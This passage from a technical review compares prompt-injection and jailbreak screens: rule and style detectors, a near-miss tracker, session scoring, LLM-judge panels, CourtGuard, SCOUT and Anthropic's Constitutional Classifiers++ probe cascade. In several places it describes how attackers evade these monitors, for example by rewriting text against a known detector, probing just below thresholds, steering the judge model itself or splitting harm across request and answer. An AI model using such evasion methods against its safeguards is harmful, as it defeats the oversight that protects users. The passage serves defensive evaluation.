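| Synthetic documents | 30 / 50 | 24 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

On the deepset prompts, alignment raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 with no false alarms on the 56 benign texts, but the engine still missed 46 of the 60 attacks. With so few benign texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%. On NotInject, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

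The extra false alarms came from overly broad synonym groups. For instance, a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can resemble a request to reveal the model's own instructions. Munirathinam plans to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63 and weaken the synonym group responsible. If the detector normalises as assumed above, a phrase of five words or fewer can't score above 0.60 without also scoring above 0.63, so the new threshold would affect only longer phrases. Once he has tuned the detector on NotInject, he'll need a different set of harmless prompts to measure the improvement.

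The rules did very well on the LLMail-Inject sample, but most submissions in that contest failed to make the assistant call its tool, and the sample contains no harmless emails. The rules did worse on AgentHarm, where they flagged 32% of the harmless agent tasks and only 25% of the harmful ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* explains that the benchmark tests whether a task is harmful, not whether it contains an injection, and that the rules react to ordinary administrative vocabulary. This excuses the low detection rate, but the false alarms would still be a serious problem for an operator whose agent does administrative work.

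### Changes in writing style

A document with a planted instruction has two authors, so the style detector looks for the point where the writing style changes. It works in five steps.

1. Divide the text into windows of 50 words, each starting 25 words after the previous one.
2. Measure nine features of each window: the frequency of words like "the" and "of", average word length, average sentence length, punctuation, the share of words that occur only once, the richness of the vocabulary, the share of command verbs, the share of capital letters, and the share of words written entirely in capitals.
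3. Rescale the nine numbers and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate how much each window differs from the next.
5. Flag the text if the largest difference exceeds a threshold.

The difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For windows with feature shares p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

If there were only three features, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a change to 30%, 30% and 40% would give a divergence of 0.03. A change to 20%, 30% and 50% would give 0.07, above the threshold of 0.06 that Munirathinam used in a later test.

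The style detector gives no verdict on short texts, where its measurements are unreliable, so adding it changed nothing on the five public sets. On the 80 synthetic documents, the rules alone caught 24 of 30 attacks. The rules and the style detector together caught all 30 with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000, but Munirathinam built those documents knowing what the detector measures.

He then tested it on 50 new documents, including emails, meeting notes and wiki pages, of which 30 contained an injection. Software generated the documents from templates, and the injected text matched the tone of its surroundings. The style detector, running alone, caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, for an F1 of 0.000. The paper describes this as a fall from 1.000 for the detector in isolation. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the rules and the style detector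 scored the 1.000 together. Still, the style detector did worse than before, since it had caught at least the six synthetic attacks that the rules missed.

With the classifier off, the engine as a whole caught 22 of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, for an F1 of 0.815. It caught all 18 attacks that tried to steal data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 3 of 6 instruction overrides and 1 of 6 attempts to extract the system prompt. The 30 attacks came from eight templates, so they are weaker evidence of how the engine would handle new attacks than 30 unrelated ones would be.

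*Beyond Pattern Matching* treats the gap between the style detector's F1 of 0.000 and the engine's 0.815 as support for combining unlike detectors. The gap shows that the other detectors worked on these documents, but Munirathinam would have had to run the engine without the style detector to find out whether the combination helped. In the published figures, the style detector caught no attacks, and its two false alarms were probably the same two the engine raised. Without it, the engine would probably have caught the same 22 attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.846.

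### Attacks aimed at one detector

Munirathinam ran two small adaptive tests in which he acted as an attacker who can read the source code. For each test, he took 20 attacks that one detector normally recognises and rewrote each once to evade that detector.

| Target | Original attacks caught by the target | Rewritten attacks caught by the target | Caught by the full engine | Caught without the classifier |
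|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment detector | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Style detector | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Both detectors failed completely when attacked alone. Munirathinam presents the full engine's 20 out of 20 as partial support for his theory, but warns against reading it as proof that the engine is unbeatable.

The texts were rewritten to evade only the style detector, so the test mostly shows how the rules and the classifier handle attacks that weren't designed to evade them. A real attacker with the source code would try to evade the whole engine, as the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* did with other defences.

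Twenty texts is also a very small sample. An engine with a true detection rate of 83% on such attacks would still catch all 20 about one time in forty, which is why the usual 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 83% to 100%. The interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 83%, an attacker who sent five unrelated texts would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one through.

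The classifier flagged all 20 texts by itself, so the other detectors added nothing to the detection rate. The test included no harmless texts, and the same classifier flags 43% of NotInject prompts, so some of its success may come from flagging anything that resembles an attack. The 20 out of 20 result and the 0.9% false-positive rate describe different settings of the engine, so an operator can't combine them.

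### Remembering near-misses

An attacker who has read the code still can't see what a particular deployment has recorded about earlier traffic. prompt-shield uses such a record in its fatigue tracker, named after metal fatigue, in which repeated loads can break metal even though each is too small to do so alone. An attacker looking for a text that passes may send many that score just below the threshold, and a screen that judges each text separately can't detect this pattern.

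The tracker calls a text a near-miss if a detector's confidence falls slightly short of the threshold, by up to 0.15 according to prompt-shield's page. For each source and each detector, it keeps a moving average

m_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)m_(t−1)

where x_t is 1 if the latest text was a near-miss and 0 otherwise, and λ determines how quickly older texts lose influence. With λ = 0.1, for example, four near-misses in a row raise m from 0 to 0.34. Once m passes a trigger level and the source has sent enough texts, the threshold for that source drops from 0.70 to 0.60. It returns to normal after a period without near-misses.

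In Munirathinam's test, the trigger level was 0.3. The engine let through ten texts from one source, each with a confidence of 0.65, then blocked an eleventh at 0.63, but it let through a text at 0.63 from another source. This confirms that the software works as designed, but the test involved no real attackers or users.

Some honest users will produce near-misses regularly. A security engineer who often asks about attacks might trigger the tracker and then get even more false alarms. The published definition of a near-miss excludes blocked texts, so a source whose texts the engine keeps blocking might never trigger the tracker. An operator could count blocked texts too, which seems worthwhile because even the successful teams in the LLMail-Inject contest failed many times before they got past a detector.

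The operator also has to decide what counts as a "source". For typed requests, the user's account is an obvious choice. For planted instructions, the source could be the website or the sender of the email. If the operator uses the account for planted instructions too, a hostile web page could make the screen stricter with the victim. The tracker is off by default.

### Scoring a whole session

The tracker can't help if every text scores well below the threshold. prompt-shield's page for an earlier release reports a detection rate of only 20% for attacks that build up over several harmless-looking messages, and the project has since added a detector for drifting topics. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general solution based on how banks detect fraud. A bank may have no reason to stop a single payment to a new recipient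 but would find ten in an hour suspicious.

Their detector calculates 42 signals each time the agent is about to act.

| Group | Signals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 11 | length, suspicious keywords, conflicting instructions |
| Session | 8 | retries, refused actions, changes of subject |
| Tool | 6 | which tool the agent wants to use, and whether it suits the request |
| Context | 6 | untrusted content, sensitive files |
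| Trajectory | 11 | increasingly risky actions, bursts of them, new email recipients |

The model is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 180 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It converts the total into a probability that the session is an attack. The software lets the agent act if the probability is below one threshold and blocks the action if it is above a second, higher one. In between, it might ask the user to confirm. Since the signals include the agent's proposed action, the check comes after the agent has read the text, so it works alongside a screen on incoming text but can't replace one.

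Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 sessions from templates and used 1,200 harmless and 1,200 attack sessions for testing. They scored each session after every turn. The precision and detection rates below are for these partial sessions, while "attacks stopped" is the share of attack sessions that never reached the harmful action.

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | Attacks stopped | Time |
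|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 25% | 100% | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text classifier, latest turn | 15% | 100% | 0.26 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Text classifier, last three turns | 55% | 99% | 0.71 | 77% | 43 ms |
| Session scoring | 66% | 90% | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The session detector stopped 92% of attacks despite a detection rate of only 66% because each session gave it several chances to catch an attack. Harmless sessions also give it several chances to raise a false alarm, and Yu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate. The detector's published precision implies at least eight times as many false alarms as the three-turn classifier raised, so part of the session detector's advantage may come from a looser threshold. It is also fast. It ran on a single processor thread, while the text classifiers relied on a graphics card and a language model with four billion parameters.

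An ablation suggests that the trajectory signals are the most useful. On their own, they reached an F1 of 0.76 and stopped 87% of attacks, while the other four groups of signals together reached 0.68 and stopped 76%. Removing the context signals slightly improved the results. The complete detector scored 0.81 in this test and 0.76 in the main one, so small differences between versions mean little.

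These results depend heavily on the templates. The attacks followed four patterns, such as reading a sensitive file and later sending information to an outsider, and several trajectory signals measure exactly those patterns. One counts the turns between a sensitive read and an external message. Yu and colleagues say the single-turn classifiers failed because the data they built spreads the evidence over several turns. prompt-shield's style detector also did well on documents its developer had built with the detector's features in mind, then caught nothing on the next set.

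Session scoring and the tracker would suit different attackers. The tracker needs no training data and can detect someone probing the screen, even across several sessions if the source stays the same. Session scoring needs labelled examples, but it can respond to a dangerous series of actions even when every message looks innocent. Neither has been tested on real traffic or against attackers who adapt to it. Ordinary office work could be harder for session scoring to handle than adaptive attackers, since an employee who asks an agent to read a confidential contract and email it to a new client produces much the same signals as someone stealing it.

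## Panels of language models as judges

A language-model judge can recognise attacks that rules and small classifiers miss, but each call takes a second or more. A panel needs several calls, so it is worth running only if it clearly beats its best member. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested whether a panel does, using prompts from chatbots run by Singapore's public service. They work for GovTech, the government's technology agency, which already uses one of their judges to screen messages to these chatbots.

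### How the judge reaches a verdict

Many judges, such as PromptArmor, get a short description of an attack and answer yes or no. Le and colleagues instead make the judge fill in a fixed form, in this order:

1. Set aside any framing, such as a fictional or academic purpose, and identify the core request.
2. Choose a draft category and a level of harm.
3. Write a critique of the draft that considers how it might be wrong.
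4. Give a final verdict, with high, medium or low confidence.

Three of the five categories are legitimate, namely workflow instructions (such as a request for a chart), factual overviews and safety knowledge (such as how to recognise a phishing email). The other two categories, detailed methods of causing harm and attempts to bypass the chatbot's rules, are attacks. The software converts the final answer into a score from 0 for a confident "safe" to 1 for a confident "attack", in steps of 0.2.

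With every model tested, this prompt gave a higher F1 than OpenAI's published jailbreak-detection prompt, which asks for a verdict directly. But the two prompts also describe attacks differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the intermediate steps contribute. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case.

### Single judges on 929 prompts

The test set has 770 benign prompts, hand-picked from real traffic to include some that look like attacks. In one, the user tells the chatbot to change its system prompt so that answers stay under 600 characters. GPT-4o wrote the 159 attack prompts and revised them using the chatbots' replies, but not the judges' verdicts.

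Some of the labels are debatable. One of the paper's five sample attacks is a question about how a community can organise in response to an unwelcome government policy. A judge that allows this question is counted as missing an attack, although many people would consider the question legitimate, and blocking it on a government chatbot could itself be a serious error.

The counts below follow from the published precision and recall. The first five rows are judges using the structured prompt.

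| Detector | Attacks caught (of 159) | Benign prompts flagged (of 770) | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 125 (78.6%) | 3 (0.4%) | 0.871 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 (89.3%) | 28 (3.6%) | 0.863 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 132 (83.0%) | 15 (1.9%) | 0.863 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 146 (91.8%) | 37 (4.8%) | 0.854 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 (86.8%) | 30 (3.9%) | 0.844 | 1.5 |
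| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 (73.6%) | 15 (1.9%) | 0.804 | 0.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 63 (39.6%) | 133 (17.3%) | 0.355 | 0.04 |
| Prompt Guard | 25 (15.7%) | 37 (4.8%) | 0.226 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.1 has the best F1 but misses 34 attacks, compared with 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than false alarms might reasonably prefer the Gemini model, which is also twice as fast. The small classifiers did badly, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model trained to apply written safety policies, came closest to the judges' performance and took a third of the time. The times were measured on different hardware, and Le and colleagues give no prices.

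The paper also reports that its judges beat Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, but the Amazon figures look wrong. The figures imply that the product flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts and only 59 of the 159 attacks, which is much worse than guessing. The scoring may have reversed the product's verdicts. If so, it would have caught 100 attacks with three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.76.

### Combining the verdicts

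To combine N judges, the software runs them in parallel and computes

mixture score = w₁s₁ + … + w_N s_N, with w₁ + … + w_N = 1

where sᵢ is judge i's score and wᵢ its weight. It flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose two judges have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first leans towards "safe" with low confidence (0.4) and the second is confident of an attack (1.0), the mixture score is 0.64, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt.

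Le and colleagues searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the combination with the highest F1 on four fifths of the prompts, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until each fifth had been the test set once. A grid is enough because two judges with six possible scores each can produce only 36 pairs of scores, and many different weights flag the same pairs.

They tried all 25 panels of two, three or four judges drawn from the five in the table. These are some of the results.

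| Panel | F1 | Change from its best smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, threshold tuned | 0.880 | – |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | +0.016 |
| GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.887 | +0.024 |
| GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.876 | −0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.835 | −0.028 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | +0.005 |
| The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | −0.003 |

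The best panel scored 0.021 higher than GPT-5.1, which is about six or seven fewer mistakes across the 929 prompts. This probably slightly overstates the gain, since it is the best of 25 results on the same data. GPT-5.1 alone scored higher than 14 of the 25 panels. Four of the ten pairs beat their better member, and two of the ten trios beat the best pair within them, but no panel of four beat the best trio within it.

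Overfitting seems to explain the losses better than conflicting signals, the explanation Le and colleagues give, because the search could always have given a weaker judge too little weight to affect the verdict. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, a pair always returns the first judge's verdict. When a pair does worse than its better member, the search must have chosen weights that happened to suit the tuning prompts, which included only about 127 attacks. More labelled data would probably reduce these losses, though it wouldn't necessarily increase the gains.

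The paper reports only F1 for the panels, so their false-positive rates are unknown. A panel is also as slow as its slowest judge, so the best pair takes about 4 seconds and the best trio about 6. Le and colleagues recommend the pair for labelling data offline. In production, GovTech runs a single Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judge.

### Whether judges from different companies err together

The formula for bagging gives a way to measure how much a panel's members overlap. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then averaging k judges reduces random error as much as averaging

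k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

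Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between judges in the same family and 0.39 between judges in different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies.

Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety-related answers, the correlation was 0.60. Some of this correlation may come from mislabelled items, where accurate judges would all be marked wrong.

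Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general items, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier models and 93.3% for the three-model panel. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, since weak judges can add independence just by making different mistakes.

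Neither study used prompt attacks, so the exact correlations may not hold for them. But the Singapore results suggest that the company behind a model is a poor guide to which judges to combine. The best pair combined two OpenAI models, while GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with Gemini 3 Flash than alone. An operator would do better to use labelled traffic to measure which judges correct each other's mistakes.

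### CourtGuard, two advocates and a judge

A screen can give its models different roles instead of polling independent judges. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), one model argues that a prompt is benign, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads both arguments and decides. All three are copies of the same small model, chosen to run on a local computer. *CourtGuard* compares this setup with a direct judge, which is the same model deciding alone.

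The attacks were 5,000 emails from the LLMail-Inject contest and the jailbreaks in a benchmark from the security company Qualifire. The benign texts were the rest of the Qualifire benchmark and 330 prompts from NotInject. Each cell shows the direct judge's rate, then CourtGuard's.

| Model | Contest emails caught | Qualifire jailbreaks caught | NotInject prompts flagged | Qualifire benign prompts flagged |
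|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% → 73.8% | 98.6% → 64.7% | 41.5% → 26.4% | 58.1% → 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% → 14.9% | 59.8% → 33.5% | 9.4% → 5.5% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% → 25.6% | 48.1% → 32.2% | 0.9% → 0.9% | 5.4% → 3.2% |

CourtGuard usually raised fewer false alarms, but it also caught fewer attacks in five of the six comparisons. (A separate table in the paper gives somewhat different detection rates on Qualifire, including 83.1% for Gemma's court.)

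A stricter threshold would also reduce both detection and false positives, but CourtGuard gave up more detection than necessary with Gemma and Llama. Its debate did worse with these models than discarding the direct judge's flags at random. On Qualifire, randomly ignoring one in nine of the Gemma judge's flags would match CourtGuard's false-positive rate and still catch 87% of jailbreaks. The same calculation for Llama gives 53%, compared with CourtGuard's 33.5%. With Phi-4-mini, the debate did slightly better than discarding flags at random.

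Wu and Maslowski suggest that a direct judge tends to assume a verdict early, while CourtGuard has to consider an innocent explanation. A well-argued defence may also persuade small models too easily. The debate takes three model calls, and the third can't start until the other two finish.

### SCOUT, choosing detectors before running them

SCOUT is designed to avoid unnecessary judge calls by predicting which detectors will be right about a particular text. It has a record of each detector's past mistakes, whereas BAGEL's router only predicts which dataset a prompt resembles. Zhang and colleagues built the record by running the seven cheap detectors and the GPT-4o judge on 400 labelled examples.

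1. It retrieves the ten examples most similar in structure, such as instructions embedded in a table, and ignores their subject.
2. For each detector, a language model with four billion parameters reads the text and the five nearest records, then predicts whether that detector will be right and how long it will take.
3. The cheap detectors that it expects to be right run in parallel. If there are none, the judge decides.
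4. Each detector's vote has the weight w = 0.6a + 0.4b, where a is its accuracy on the ten retrieved examples and b its accuracy on all 400.
5. SCOUT computes v, the share of the total weight that voted "attack". If v or 1 − v reaches a threshold τ, that side wins.
6. Otherwise the judge decides, unless the predictor expects it to be wrong, in which case the vote stands.

For example, suppose three detectors run with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the first two flag the text. Then v = 1.7/2.2 = 0.77. SCOUT flags the text immediately if τ is 0.75, but sends it to the judge if τ is 0.875.

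The predictor learned from 29,551 examples of detectors being right or wrong. Further training rewarded each correct prediction, with a bonus of up to the same amount for a good time estimate, and gave no reward for a wrong prediction. On new texts, its predictions of whether a lightweight detector would be right were correct 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a simple lookup of similar examples.

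The threshold controls how often SCOUT pays for the judge.

| Setting | Attacks caught | Benign texts flagged | Time for 450 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.55 | 89.4% | 20.5% | 87 s |
| τ = 0.75 | 92.5% | 12.8% | 222 s |
| τ = 0.875 | 93.7% | 7.2% | 395 s |
| Judge on every text | 88.2% | 2.1% | 656 s |

With a higher τ in this range, the system catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms but takes longer, so the operator is mainly choosing between speed and accuracy. Since the predictor also estimates running times, the operator can choose τ in advance to fit a time budget. At the highest setting shown, 57% of texts go to the judge. These take about 1.54 seconds, slightly longer than the 1.46 seconds they would take with the judge alone, but the average across all texts falls to 0.88 seconds.

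The gains over fixed cascades are modest. SCOUT caught seven more attacks than the plain cascade, which has no predictor, and took 15% less time, but it raised one more false alarm. Compared with a cascade that gives every vote equal weight, SCOUT caught four more attacks and took 23% less time, again with one more false alarm. Zhang and colleagues picked τ = 0.875 using results on the same 450 texts, which probably favours SCOUT a little.

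How SCOUT compares with the judge depends on how common attacks are. If one text in a hundred were malicious, SCOUT would raise about 90 more false alarms than the judge for each additional attack it caught.

Zhang and colleagues then added two more lightweight detectors to the pool and ran SCOUT with the same threshold on three other benchmarks of 1,000 texts each. Each cell gives the attacks caught, the benign texts flagged and the total time.

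| Benchmark | SCOUT | GPT-4o judge on every text |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 97.4% / 3.2% / 309 s | 95.6% / 16.8% / 1,654 s |
| IPI | 87.2% / 7.0% / 915 s | 85.6% / 5.0% / 1,504 s |
| IHEval | 86.2% / 17.4% / 524 s | 99.2% / 37.4% / 1,476 s |

The improvement on BIPIA was large partly because the trained detectors had learned from other BIPIA texts. The DeBERTa classifier alone was right on 93.2% of this test, more than the judge. IHEval tests conflicts between instructions from sources with different authority, and most of the lightweight detectors performed close to chance there. SCOUT was faster than the judge and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed 14% of attacks, while the judge missed 1%.

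Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the predictor's base model to label attacks directly. It caught 97.6% of attacks in the 450 texts, more than SCOUT did, but only 25% to 47% on the other three benchmarks. That drop is better evidence for SCOUT's design than the small gains over cascades, since a router can switch to another detector when one stops working. But adding detectors doesn't always help. When the same two detectors were added to the pool, SCOUT's detection rate on the 450 texts fell from 93.7% to 89.8%, while its false-positive rate fell from 7.2% to 5.1%.

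### When the judge reads an attack

A judge has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions meant for the judge. If the judge has no tools, the worst it can do is return the wrong verdict, but that is enough to let the attack reach the agent.

Wu and Maslowski respond by choosing models they consider powerful enough to resist injection, but they don't test this assumption. The low detection rates of the two smaller models don't show whether those models were injected, because a judge may miss an attack without following any instruction in it. CourtGuard also gives the attacker an indirect route to the judge, since the advocates' arguments may repeat or reflect what the attacker wrote.

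Le and colleagues don't answer the objection directly. Their fixed form makes the judge reconsider its draft, which may help it detect manipulation, but the judge's instructions and the attacker's text still reach the model through the same channel. The full prompt is also public. The 159 attacks targeted the chatbots behind the judge, so the results don't show how well the judge would resist an attempt to steer it.

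SCOUT's rules and small classifiers don't follow instructions, so an attacker can't steer them this way. But its predictor is a language model that also reads the text, so an attacker might steer it into a wrong prediction that keeps the judge from running. Zhang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

Attackers in the LLMail-Inject contest found the judge harder to get past than the text classifier, but some teams succeeded. A panel would add protection if a text that steers one judge usually fails to steer the others. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured the correlations on ordinary questions, while an attacker would search for the rare text that misleads every judge.

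## Constitutional Classifiers++, a cascade in production

SCOUT sent more than half of its test texts to the judge, but a service with millions of users would need to escalate a far smaller share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran on a month of its own traffic. The cascade sent about 5.5% of that traffic to its second stage.

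Unlike the other screens, Constitutional Classifiers++ looks only for malicious requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It doesn't look for injected instructions, so it would pass an email that tells an agent to forward the user's files. Because it judges the model's answer as well as the request, it runs alongside the model and can stop an answer partway through, whereas a screen in front of the model has to decide before the model answers.

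### The 2025 version

Anthropic's first version started from a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used them to write many example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic added variety by translating some and rewriting others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the pair reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. In a public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal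 jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Because the first version judged requests and answers separately, attackers could succeed by making each look harmless on its own. An answer such as "use the second one, but halve the amount" could be about a cake or a poison, depending on the question. The newer design replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then rechecks the whole exchange every few words as the model writes its answer.

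Disguising an exchange also makes the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap worries them because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each design using eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time even if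 the two designs were equally easy to attack. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

### What a cascade costs

Constitutional Classifiers++ puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one to save computation. As in any cascade, the average computation per exchange is c₁ + q · c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the computation each stage uses per exchange and q is the share of exchanges escalated to the second stage.

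In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per request, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. Even with no escalation, compute would have fallen by only 23%, so a large further saving required a first stage that used much less compute.

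The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which alone cut computation threefold.

### Why the first stage can raise more false alarms

If a first stage blocks whatever it flags, each of its false alarms becomes a refusal. If it only escalates, the second stage can still clear the harmless exchanges, and the user notices nothing. Let f₁ be the share of benign exchanges that the first stage flags, and f₂ the share of those that the second stage also flags. Let d₁ and d₂ be the same shares for malicious exchanges. Then

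false-positive rate = f₁ · f₂

detection rate = d₁ · d₂

Suppose, again for illustration, that f₁ is 10%, f₂ is 0.5%, d₁ is 98% and d₂ is 95%. The cascade wrongly refuses 0.05% of benign exchanges, although its first stage flags 10% of them, and it detects 93.1% of attacks. A perfect second stage would raise detection only to 98%, because it never receives the 2% of attacks that the first stage misses.

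Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests, though they don't publish the share. The first stage keeps checking the answer as it is written, so it can still flag an attack it missed at the start, but by then the user may have read part of the answer.

### A linear probe as the first stage

The final design replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For token t of an exchange, it computes

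z_t = W · ψ_t + b, and p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

where ψ_t is the list of the model's activations at that token, taken from every layer, and W and b are learned. The total z_t is called a logit, and it is positive when the probability is above one half.

The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

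Training the probe is harder than this suggests. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may open with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that introduction a low score. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag:

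z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

They also weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest averages:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, p̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 otherwise, p̄_t is the probability that corresponds to z̄_t, and BCE is binary cross-entropy.

If the averaged logits at three points in a harmful answer are −3, −2 and 4, their weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%, so the probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a benign exchange, most of the weight also falls on the highest score, so a brief false alarm incurs a heavy penalty. This makes sense because a single flag can cut off the rest of an answer.

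The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), all from testers whose attacks were not in the training data. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got a harmful answer past the probe, making it nearly as effective as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. WildChat covers everyday use, so the refusal rate on it is probably a poor guide to how often a chemist would be refused.

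Anthropic can build such a probe for Claude, and anyone who runs an open model can build one for it, but an operator who uses a model through an API usually can't see the activations required to build one.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

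z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a 60% probability of harm and the classifier gives 95%, the logits are 0.41 and 2.94. The combined logit is 1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. If the classifier had given 5%, the combined probability would have been 25%. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly high probe score, but a very high probe score is harder to outweigh.

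The probe and the Haiku classifier were worth combining because they tend to rank attacks differently. Their scores on attacks had a lower rank correlation than those of two external classifiers of different sizes, and adding the probe to the Haiku classifier improved detection far more than adding the second external classifier did. All were trained on the same kind of data, but the external classifiers take text as input, while the probe uses the guarded model's activations. BAGEL's copies, by contrast, share an architecture but have different training data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the ensembles' results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

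The probe influences both stages, so an attacker who lowers its score makes escalation less likely and also lowers the final score. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The Constitutional Classifiers++ paper does not separately test attacks that target the probe.

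### A month of real traffic

Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment normally means recording a system's verdicts without acting on them. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Computation (rebuilt 2025 system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
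|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
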